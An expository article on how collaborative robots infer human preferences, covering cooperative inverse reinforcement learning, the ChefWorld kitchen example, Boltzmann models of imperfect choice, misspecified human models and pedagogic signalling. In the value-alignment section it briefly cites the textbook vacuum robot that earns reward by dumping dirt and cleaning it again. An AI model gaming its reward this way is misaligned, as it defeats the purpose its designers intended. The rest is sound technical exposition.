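# Inferring human preferences in human-robot collaboration when the human is imperfectly rational and unsure what the robot believes

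## The collaboration problem and the game that models it

A collaborative robot often has to start working with a person before anyone has told it exactly what the person wants. Researchers in preference inference study how the robot can work this out from the person's actions during the task. People make mistakes, so a single action is weak evidence. They also choose their actions partly by guessing what the robot has understood so far, and they can guess wrong. Methods for this problem combine game theory and probability with models of human choice from psychology.

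Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, introduced ChefWorld, a toy kitchen for studying the problem. A woman wants to make either soup or salad, and a robot arm helps her. Both dishes need bread, sliced and then toasted. Soup also needs tomatoes, chopped and then puréed, and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Either partner can slice and chop, but only the robot can toast or purée, so she cannot finish either dish without it. She cannot or will not tell the robot which dish she wants, and the team earns its reward only by completing that dish.

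For a few turns the robot can help without knowing which recipe the human wants, since both use toast and chopped tomatoes. After that it has to commit to one, because puréeing the tomatoes spoils the salad and adding spinach spoils the soup.

### States, rewards and beliefs

A state describes everything about the world that matters to the task at one moment. In the kitchen, the spinach is absent or chopped, the tomatoes are absent, chopped or puréed, and the bread is absent, sliced or toasted, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. An action, such as slicing the bread or waiting, leads from one state to the next, possibly with some randomness. A reward is a number that scores what happens, here 1 for the right dish and 0 for anything else. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the right dish finished three turns from now contributes a reward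 of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. To compare actions one needs their Q-values. The Q-value of action a in state s is the total discounted reward to expect from taking a now and acting well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. Toasting the bread gives no immediate reward, but its Q-value is positive because it brings the meal closer.

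All this supposes that the decision-maker can see the whole state. The robot cannot, because the recipe is part of what matters and it is in the woman's head. What the robot can hold is a belief, a probability for each recipe, which it revises by Bayes' rule: multiply the old probability of each recipe by the probability that she would have acted as she did if she wanted it, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the robot starts at even odds. Suppose also that she would chop spinach next six times in ten if she wanted salad, and once in ten, by mistake, if she wanted soup. She chops spinach. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for salad and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for soup, and after rescaling the robot gives salad a probability of about 0.86. (Where numbers like 0.6 and 0.1 come from is a question about human choice.)

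A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the general model of decisions in which part of the state is hidden. The decision-maker receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden part. For the kitchen robot, the recipe is the hidden part and the woman's actions are the observations. A policy could depend on the entire history of observations and actions, but *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains a classic result that the best policy depends on this history only through the current belief about the hidden part.

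### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes its definition of IRL from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in this form in 2000.

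IRL usually assumes that the robot only watches. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes the learner as a passive observer who analyses demonstrations offline. IRL also usually assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if she were alone, without considering what an observer might learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption. Some versions of IRL allow the expert to make random errors, but they still assume she isn't trying to teach the observer.

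In ChefWorld, a woman who was literally alone, without a robot, would never get her toast. Fisac and colleagues take "alone" to mean that she behaves as if the robot already knew the recipe. Under either reading, she has no reason to show the robot which recipe she wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in the plan of having a robot learn a person's reward function by IRL and then pursue it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that sees someone wants coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself, when it should help her get some. The second, deeper fault is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. The person could teach better by explaining the steps and showing where the spare supplies are, and the robot could learn better by asking about the button with the steam symbol and trying the task itself. IRL leaves no room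 for this because it assumes that the robot only watches and that the person, an expert, acts as if she were alone.

### The game

Their replacement, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game in which human and robot share one reward function and only the human knows what it is. More recent work, such as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, calls it an assistance game. Formally it is a tuple,

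⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

whose terms have a plain reading in the kitchen:

- S is the set of world states, the 18 conditions of the ingredients.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the robot. Both sets contain slicing, chopping and waiting; only A_R contains toasting and puréeing.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of the next state, given the present one and both players' actions.
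- Θ is the set of possible preference parameters, here {soup, salad}. The symbol θ stands for any member of the set and θ̂ for the true one.
- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward when the preference is θ. The same finished salad scores 1 under one value of θ and 0 under the other.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution from which the starting state and the preference come. Both players know it, so it also supplies the robot's initial belief.
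- γ is the discount factor.

Play begins with a draw from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not. On every turn, both see the state and act, each sees what the other did, and the state changes. The order of moves varies between papers. In the 2016 version, the two choose at the same time. Fisac and colleagues let the human see the robot's action before choosing, reasoning that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do once it has started moving. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human go first.

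Both players collect the reward, but the robot's policy takes only states and actions as its input, so the robot cannot read the recipe off the score. A solution is a pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the robot, and the best pair maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)

summed over all turns t and averaged over the possible preferences. This repairs the coffee fault. The robot's objective never changes: it is to maximise her reward, and learning only improves its estimate of what that is. Nor does anyone have to program an urge to teach or to learn into either player, because both gain when the robot understands.

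A simpler model treats the woman as part of the environment, a fixed source of clues inside a POMDP, as Alan Fern and colleagues did in 2014. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make her a player instead, because under the simpler model she has no incentive to teach.

### Why acting as if alone is not optimal

The 2016 paper uses an example about office supplies to prove that the difference matters. The woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Her preference θ is a number between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ to her, and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

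Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Acting as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that uses IRL infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation shows that making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert acting as if alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

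So a robot that expects expert behaviour gives its user a reason to depart from it, which undermines the assumption behind IRL. The theorem is only that such games exist, and in this one the robot makes about fifty times as much as the woman does, so a better inference is worth nearly any sacrifice on her part. But the effect does not depend on that imbalance. Hadfield-Menell describes another kitchen, in which each partner prepares one ingredient per round. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat; tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Starting with the meat is a correct first step for either dish, so the robot can't infer from it which one she wants and may guess wrong on its next move. If she always starts with bread when she wants a sandwich and tomatoes when she wants soup, she sacrifices nothing, and the meal is certain to be ready in two rounds,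 where it could otherwise take three.

### Why roboticists call this value alignment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered CIRL as a formal definition of the value-alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what the people it serves want. They begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we desire. In a textbook example they use to show what can go wrong, a vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In CIRL, the robot starts out uncertain about its purpose and learns it, instead of having someone specify it in advance.

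Economists study a related problem between employers and employees, but an employee has desires of her own. The robot in a CIRL game has none, and any mistake it makes comes only from not knowing θ.

People who build collaborative robots use "value alignment" in a practical, narrow sense. Fisac and colleagues want robots that infer their users' objectives and adapt to them during a task. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, use the term for the degree to which goals align dynamically within a task. In this sense, a robot that assigns soup a probability of 0.99 is aligned with one cook about one meal. Fisac and colleagues expect work on this small problem to help with the general one for advanced AI. They may be right, but a kitchen task with two recipes cannot test that.

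### What the game takes for granted

The game has one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing aims as an interesting extension but do not develop it. If her husband wants the salad, θ has no single true value for the robot to find.

Her preference is also fixed, and she knows it from the start. Hadfield-Menell considers someone who does not yet know what kind of coffee she likes and tries several to find out. A robot that assumes she already knows will mistake every experiment for a preference. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection to assistance games in general, which is that the robot is uncertain about which utility function the human has, but never about whether a utility function is the right way to represent her values. I expect this to matter little for a choice between soup and salad, since a wish for soup is easy to write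 as a reward. It matters more for any attempt to extend the method to values in the ordinary sense.

The robot can infer the true preference only if Θ, the set of candidate preferences, includes it, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. If Θ leaves out bruschetta, a cook who wants it will see the robot grow steadily more confident about the wrong dish. Hadfield-Menell shows, for a robot that receives orders, that leaving out features the person cares about can cause mistakes that persist however long the robot observes her.

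CIRL allows the human to simply tell the robot what they want, although ChefWorld does not. The human's action set, A_H, could include saying "soup", and a robot that understood the word perfectly would know what the human wanted after one turn. ChefWorld rules out speech to represent cases where people find it hard to state what they want, or too much trouble to keep stating it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

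Suppose the woman wants soup, but the robot's belief about θ, b_R, gives salad a probability of 0.8. Her best move depends on what she thinks b_R is, which is her second-order belief, b_H(b_R). If she thinks the robot has already concluded that she wants soup, she will slice bread. If she thinks it considers salad more likely, she has reason to do something that a salad-maker would not. When the robot sees her slice bread, she may think it already knows what she wants, or she may be indifferent to how much she tells it. To judge which, the robot needs a belief about b_H(b_R), she needs a belief about that belief, and so on. Fisac and colleagues note that games in which one side knows more than the other generally produce such an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, even when the games don't unfold over time.

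Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the regress by reducing the game to a POMDP in which b_R is the only belief that anyone has to track. This works because everything the robot learns about θ comes from states and actions that the woman has seen too, and both know P₀. If she also knows the rule the robot uses to interpret her actions, she can calculate b_R exactly, so no uncertainty remains for higher-order beliefs to represent.

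This solution assumes that the human is perfectly rational, always picking the action with the highest Q-value, and that she knows the robot's belief. To know it, she must know the robot's starting belief and updating rule, and redo the calculation after every move. Fisac and colleagues dropped the first assumption in 2017 by making the human more likely to choose better actions, but not certain to choose the best. They kept the second. In their model she can compute or infer b_R, and any errors she makes in doing so are treated as part of the randomness in her choices. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, object that people cannot read a robot's belief directly. Their algorithm, PFHDP, tracks the human's estimate of that belief, b_H(b_R), as a separate quantity with its own updates. The separation matters because random slips tend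 to cancel out over many turns, whereas a cook who wrongly thinks the robot has understood her will keep leaving out the same clue.

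## Inferring preferences from imperfect choices

When the woman chopped spinach, the robot needed two numbers to revise its belief: how likely she was to do that if she wanted salad, and how likely if she wanted soup. A model of human choice has to supply them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple one in 1959. Each option a has a positive weight v(a), and a person picks it with probability

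P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(a′)

where the sum runs over all her options. She picks an option with twice the weight twice as often, and the ratio between two options stays the same whatever else is on offer.

Luce's rule leaves the weights open. Fisac and colleagues use a common special case, the Boltzmann or softmax rule, in which an action's weight rises exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

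Q now depends on θ, because how good an action is depends on what she wants. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably she picks the better action. The odds that she picks one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). If one action is better by 0.2, she picks it about 2.7 times as often as the other with β = 5, but only 1.1 times as often with β = 0.5. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1. In between, she is more likely to pick a slightly worse action than a much worse one.

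Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually assume a person always picks what is best for her, but for reasons an observer only partly sees. If the unseen part of each option's value follows an extreme-value distribution, her choices fit the softmax formula. Her choices then look noisy because the robot lacks information, not because she makes mistakes. For example, she may be waiting because the chopping board is wet, which the robot can't see. The robot's calculation is the same under either interpretation, but it has less reason to correct her if she knows something it doesn't.

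The choice probability then serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. After seeing action a in state s, the robot sets

b′_R(θ) ∝ P(a | s, θ) b_R(θ)

and rescales as before.

### One wait, three values of β

The following example uses invented numbers. The woman can chop tomatoes, add spinach or wait. If she wants soup, the Q-values are 1.0 for tomatoes, 0.8 for waiting and 0 for spinach. If she wants salad, they are 1.0 for tomatoes, 1.0 for spinach and 0.5 for waiting. The robot initially gives soup a probability of 0.20, and she waits.

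Take β = 2. If she wants soup, the weights are e² = 7.39 for tomatoes, e^1.6 = 4.95 for waiting and e⁰ = 1 for spinach, so she waits with probability 4.95 / 13.34 = 0.37. If she wants salad, the weights are 7.39, 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and she waits with probability 2.72 / 17.50 = 0.16. Multiplying by the starting beliefs gives 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.074 for soup and 0.80 × 0.16 = 0.124 for salad (before rounding), and rescaling gives soup 0.37. The same steps at other values of β give:

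| β | P(wait) if soup | P(wait) if salad | Robot's belief in soup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Waiting is a mistake whichever recipe she wants, but a smaller one if she wants soup. The more reliable the robot assumes she is, the more strongly a wait suggests soup. A robot that assumed she was perfectly rational could not interpret the wait, because it would assign waiting zero probability under both recipes.

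If the robot assumes β = 0.5 when her β is really 5, it learns too slowly. It would need to see her wait six times before it thought soup more likely than salad, when one wait should have been enough, and the meal may end before then. The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose she wants soup and her β is really 0.5, but the robot assumes 5. If she faces this same choice on a hundred evenings, she will typically chop tomatoes on 40, wait on 36 and add spinach by mistake on 24. With β set to 5, the robot treats each spinach choice as 98 times as likely if she wants salad as if she wants soup, so the 24 mistakes outweigh her other choices and it becomes virtually certain that she wants salad. With the right β, the same hundred choices would lead it to assign soup a probability of about 0.89.

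This seems to conflict with a result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, but that result holds only if the rescaled reward is among the robot's candidates. Only the product of β and reward affects her choices, so a woman with a β of 0.5 behaves just like a woman with a β of 5 whose rewards are a tenth as large. A robot that could consider rewards of any size would conclude that she wants soup, but only mildly, and would still cook the right dish. The kitchen robot has just two candidates, soup at full strength and salad at full strength, and neither fits her choices well, though salad fits slightly better.

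### Where β comes from

Researchers usually choose the value of β, which represents how rational the human is assumed to be. Fisac and colleagues tried 1, 2.5 and 5 in a version of ChefWorld with four recipes. At β = 1, a robot using ordinary IRL got the right meal made 24% of the time, no better than picking a recipe at random. Its success rate was 46% at β = 5 and 71% when the human was perfectly rational. Li and colleagues also test PFHDP at several values. Dragan writes the model without β, as exp(reward), so the size of the rewards determines how rational the human is assumed to be. Because reward size has this effect, a β of 5 in one study is comparable to a β of 5 in another only if both use the same reward scale.

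A researcher can also fit β to data by telling people which dish to make and finding the value that makes their recorded choices most probable. This method assumes people will be as reliable in the real task as in the test.

The remaining option is for the robot to learn β during the task, by keeping a joint belief about the recipe and her reliability. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, do this for another limitation, the rate at which a simulated user's memory decays. In the kitchen example, suppose the robot starts at even odds between β = 0.5 and β = 5, with soup at 0.20 as before. After she waits once, it gives soup a probability of 0.33, which is a sensible compromise. It also gives β = 0.5 a probability of 0.78, because waiting is never the best action and is therefore evidence that she makes mistakes. The leading explanation, at 0.59, is now that she wants salad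 and is unreliable. The difficulty is that what she wants and how badly she chooses can both explain the same action.

### Preference or irrationality?

Even when the robot has the right model of choice, behaviour does not fully determine the person's rewards, though much of this ambiguity is fairly harmless. Adding the same amount to the value of every action changes none of the softmax probabilities. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that the same holds in games where one player responds to another by softmax, so an observer can recover the responder's average rewards only up to a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a larger ambiguity. Suppose the woman gets extra reward whenever she arrives in a certain state and loses it on the next turn, adjusted for discounting. The two changes cancel, so she behaves exactly as before, and watching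 her cannot reveal whether the extra reward exists. This can matter if the robot uses the inferred reward in a kitchen with different appliances, where the changes may no longer cancel. Neither problem arises in ChefWorld, because the two candidate rewards are fully specified beforehand.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's behaviour alone doesn't determine her preferences. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. For example, a woman who makes soup may want soup and choose her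 actions well. She may also want nothing and act by rote, or hate soup and always choose the worst available action.

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the paper's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The sensible explanation of a person has to include her biases, which takes a long program, while an explanation on which she acts by rote only has to copy what she does. The sensible explanation can also be turned into its opposite with a few more symbols, by putting a minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner to undo it. Simplicity therefore gives the robot almost no reason to conclude that the woman loves soup rather than hates it.

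The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their theorem fails in some contrived languages. Their claim is about reasonable languages, a notion nobody has defined precisely. But their basic point doesn't depend on simplicity. Although seeing someone act optimally in enough different environments can settle many ordinary ambiguities of IRL, more data won't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the robot knows perfectly what the human would do in every state.

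They answer that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. They suggest that people rely on these too, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model already makes several. Requiring β to be positive rules out the possibility that the woman hates soup and always fails to avoid it. Fixing β determines how much of her behaviour the robot attributes to error. Limiting Θ to two recipes rules out the possibility that she wants nothing. These assumptions are easy to accept in a kitchen, and with them the theorem causes no problem. But the theorem also implies that if one of them is false, her behaviour may not reveal it.

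### Mistakes that random noise misses

Under the Boltzmann rule, the human is always most likely to take the best action. This is the rule's strongest assumption about people, and many familiar human errors violate it.

One alternative keeps this claim and changes only the size of the mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) models a partner who takes the best action with probability q and otherwise picks at random from all the actions. This is usually called ε-greedy choice, with ε = 1 − q. It describes lapses whose probability doesn't depend on how bad the mistake is, such as pressing the wrong button or not paying attention, and it limits how much they distort the inference. At q = 0.9, if she splits her choices evenly between equally good actions, one helping of spinach favours salad by about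 14 to 1, compared with 98 to 1 under the Boltzmann rule at β = 5. But the robot also loses the information in small mistakes. Waiting isn't the best action under either recipe, so it has the same probability under both, and seeing her wait leaves the robot's belief in soup at 0.20.

Lin and colleagues trained their agent for q = 0.9 and then paired it with simulated partners on a 64-cell grid with nine tasks. As q fell from 1 to 0.6, rewards dropped for both their agent and the three methods they compared it with. Their separate parameter for how sensibly the partner chooses the next task mattered less than q, which affects every move.

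Biases push choices in a consistent direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, build a collection of them by altering one part at a time of the calculation that gives a state its value:

| Bias | What changes in her calculation | The mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | She raises each outcome's probability to a power n, then rescales | With n above 1, she treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
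| Optimism | She multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescales | With ω above 0, she expects things to turn out well; below 0, badly |
| Loss aversion | She counts a gain r as log(1 + r) and a loss as −c log(1 + the size of the loss) | With a large c, she gives up good prospects to avoid losses |
| Myopia | She uses too small a discount factor, or looks only h steps ahead | She takes a small reward nearby and misses a bigger one further off |
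| Duration neglect | She weighs up the best moment to come instead of the total | She puts up with a long dull stretch for one high point |

The loss-aversion formula also makes her cautious about gains. Offered a certain reward of 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing, she takes the 4, even though the gamble is worth 5 on average, because the formula values the 4 at log 5, or 1.61, and the gamble at half of log 11, or 1.20. A robot that ignores her attitude to risk will conclude that she doesn't care much for the prize, and will become more confident of this each time she turns the gamble down. ChefWorld can't show this error because its only rewards are 0 and 1, and the formula just rescales them.

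Limited planning is the easiest of these to see in a physical task. Dragan describes experiments in which a robot handed people objects that they then had to put somewhere. Her model assumes that people are greedy, meaning that they take hold of a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist an arm or change grip to set it down. Greedy people choose the same poor grip each time, whereas noise would spread their grips around the best one. Because the robot could predict the mistake, it could prevent it by holding the mug so that the comfortable grip was also a good one for putting it down.

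A human who chooses an action to inform the robot also departs from what an expert acting alone would do, but this departure is deliberate and needs its own model.

### When the robot has the wrong model

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when a robot treats a biased person as merely noisy. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward is unknown, so the robot's answer couldn't be checked against it. In 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards, the robot watched a simulated person with one of the biases and inferred her reward by exact Bayesian calculation. When it assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10, it could end up worse off than if it had ignored her and kept its starting belief. In one grid, for example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one. The robot wrongly assumes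 she has seen both, and concludes that the nearby one must be worth nearly as much.

Getting the type of bias right often helped a great deal, even when its strength was wrong. A robot that modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting, when the person was actually planning only a few steps ahead, still did better than one that assumed the person's errors were random.

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the robot has an accurate model of it, as Chan and colleagues' robot did in a simulated driving task. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their preferences about speed, while those who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they preferred, so the robot learned almost nothing from them. Random error can help in a similar way. Someone who always picks soup over salad never reveals how much she prefers it, but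 if she picks soup six times in ten, the robot can infer that her preference is slight.

In practice, a robot's model of a person will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a small error in the model can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any set of demonstrations, a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the robot's model in every state, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. They do this by altering the person's probabilities at exactly the actions the robot observed. They acknowledge that such a person is unlikely to exist.

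Their other main theorem is more encouraging. Let D be the average gap between the person's real choice probabilities and the robot's model, over the states she visits. (They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

so a better model of the person guarantees a smaller bound on the error. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must never make her more likely to pick vanilla again. They give a simple navigation problem in which this fails. The bound may also be loose. For a person who misjudges how the world responds to her actions, D itself has a bound that contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

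In their simulations the error did grow gradually with D, both in grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the players from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the robot's estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily. This is the best evidence here from real people, but it is limited because the researchers used imitation learning to fit a single policy to all ten players, and the robot had to infer only one number.

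These findings agree with those of Chan and colleagues, and with the hundred evenings in the kitchen. Hong and colleagues show that slightly wrong models are usually safe. Treating a short-sighted person as far-sighted can be a large error, and so is setting β to 5 when it is 0.5.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the human had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two products on its merits and buys the other, and the robot concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot mistakes the human's best available option for the worst and updates towards the opposite of what the human wants. Suppose the woman in the kitchen doesn't know there is any spinach. At β = 5, her wait should then raise the robot's belief in soup only to 0.47, but a robot that thinks she saw the spinach and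 left it alone will raise that belief to 0.63.

Recent work confirms that more data doesn't correct the errors caused by a wrong model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the goal, the resulting bias remains however many demonstrations the robot sees. The error may not be apparent from the estimate, either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

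An approximate reward can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps applied IRL to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16–24%. But drivers choose routes repeatedly and can ignore a bad suggestion, while a cook working with a robot may make a soup only once and find that the robot has already chopped the tomatoes with the spinach.

Nearly all this research also assumes that the person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes this assumption in earlier methods that allow for human error. Hong and colleagues did simulate people who were still learning Lunar Lander, but each simulated learner stayed at one level of skill. Someone cooking with an unfamiliar robot is still learning what it can do and how it responds, so her mistakes in the first minute may be a poor guide to her mistakes in the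 tenth.

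## When the human acts to teach the robot

So far the woman's choices have depended on the state of the kitchen and the recipe she wants, but not on what the robot believes. Researchers call someone who chooses this way a literal human, because she acts as if the robot had nothing to learn from her. A pedagogic human also considers what her action will teach the robot. A literal robot assumes its partner is literal, while a pragmatic robot assumes she chose her action knowing the robot would learn from it.

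Fisac and colleagues model the pedagogic human by making her Q-values depend on the robot's belief as well as on the state. Their Q-value is

Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ)

which is the reward the team can expect if the robot believes b_R, the two partners do a_H and a_R, and she wants θ. An action that changes the robot's belief also changes what the robot does next, so it can be worth taking even if it does nothing for the food. For the same reason she may avoid a useful action, if the robot would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

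### Her choice and the robot's reading of it

The last step of a meal is enough to show how this works. Suppose the bread is toasted, the tomatoes are chopped and there is no spinach. Puréeing the tomatoes would finish the soup, which only the robot can do. Chopping spinach would finish the salad, which either partner can do. The woman moves first and either chops spinach or waits, and then the robot makes the last move. The robot gives soup a probability of 0.20, her β is 5, the right dish is worth 1, and discounting is left out to keep the sums short. (These numbers are invented.)

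A literal human who wants soup waits 99.3% of the time, because spinach would ruin it. If she wants salad, she treats the robot as knowing the recipe, so she doesn't mind which of them chops the spinach and waits half the time. When a literal robot sees her wait, its belief that she wants soup therefore rises only to 0.33. It then chops the spinach, which ruins the soup if that is what she wanted.

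Now suppose that the robot will purée the tomatoes if she waits, and that she knows this. If she wants salad, she should no longer wait, and does so only by mistake, with probability 0.007. If she wants soup, she waits 99.3% of the time, as before. Seeing her wait now raises the robot's belief in soup to 0.97, so it is right to purée. Each policy makes sense given the other, which makes the pair a fixed point.

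Fisac and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in a full game of ChefWorld. A human wants soup, but the robot initially expects her to want salad. On the second turn, she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it concludes that she wants soup and helps her finish it. When she takes the same actions with a literal robot, it never works out which recipe she wants.

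In general, a fixed point has to satisfy three equations at once:

P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′_R(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R, θ) b_R(θ)

Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′_R, a′_H, a′_R; θ)]

The first equation is the Boltzmann rule, the second is Bayes' rule, and the third is the usual equation for Q-values with the robot's belief added. E is an average over what may happen next, and a prime marks the next turn. The equations are circular. Q depends on b′_R, the belief the robot will hold once it has seen her action, and that belief depends on how likely she was to choose the action, which in turn depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues model the robot as fully rational, so it takes the action with the highest expected Q under its current belief. They work backwards from the end of the game and solve the circular equations at every step.

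The idea comes from psychology. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, studied a teacher who picks examples d to convey a hypothesis h, and a learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

The number α, which plays a similar role to β, sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. To find a solution, one can start with a guess about the teacher, work out what a learner would infer, then what a teacher facing that learner would choose, and repeat until nothing changes. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices end up close to the result, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

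They tested this with a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner guesses where the rectangle is. If the learner draws the tightest rectangle around two inside points, the teacher should mark opposite corners, and if the teacher marks opposite corners, the tightest rectangle is the right guess. The 18 students who played the teacher did much as the model predicts. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the boundary. Students who believed that a teacher had picked the points also tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners. No student in either role had a real partner, so the experiment did not test teachers and learners playing together.

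Shafto's teacher wants the learner to believe the right thing, but Fisac and colleagues changed that goal. In their model, the woman in the kitchen wants dinner, and she teaches the robot only as far as that helps her get it.

### When a signal could mean two things

There can be more than one fixed point, even in the example above. Suppose the robot will chop spinach if she waits. She then gets salad whatever she does, so she is equally likely to chop or wait whichever dish she wants. Waiting therefore gives the robot no information about her preference, its belief that she wants soup stays at 0.20, and chopping spinach is the right response. This pair of policies is also consistent, but it is worse. If she wants soup one evening in five, as the robot believes, she gets the right dish 80% of the time, compared with 99% at the first fixed point.

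In other cases the fixed points are equally good. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is to press the button that matches the object's colour. But if she thinks the robot will take red to mean blue, she will press red when she wants the blue object, and the robot will be right to bring the blue one. The equations favour neither convention. People usually settle such cases by picking the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues leave building this into a robot to later work.

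Shafto and colleagues get a single answer by fixing where the reasoning starts, usually with a teacher who picks examples at random. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with the literal human and do only one round of reasoning. They work out how a literal robot would respond to her, then how a pedagogic human would choose with that robot, and then how a pragmatic robot should interpret the pedagogic human's choices.

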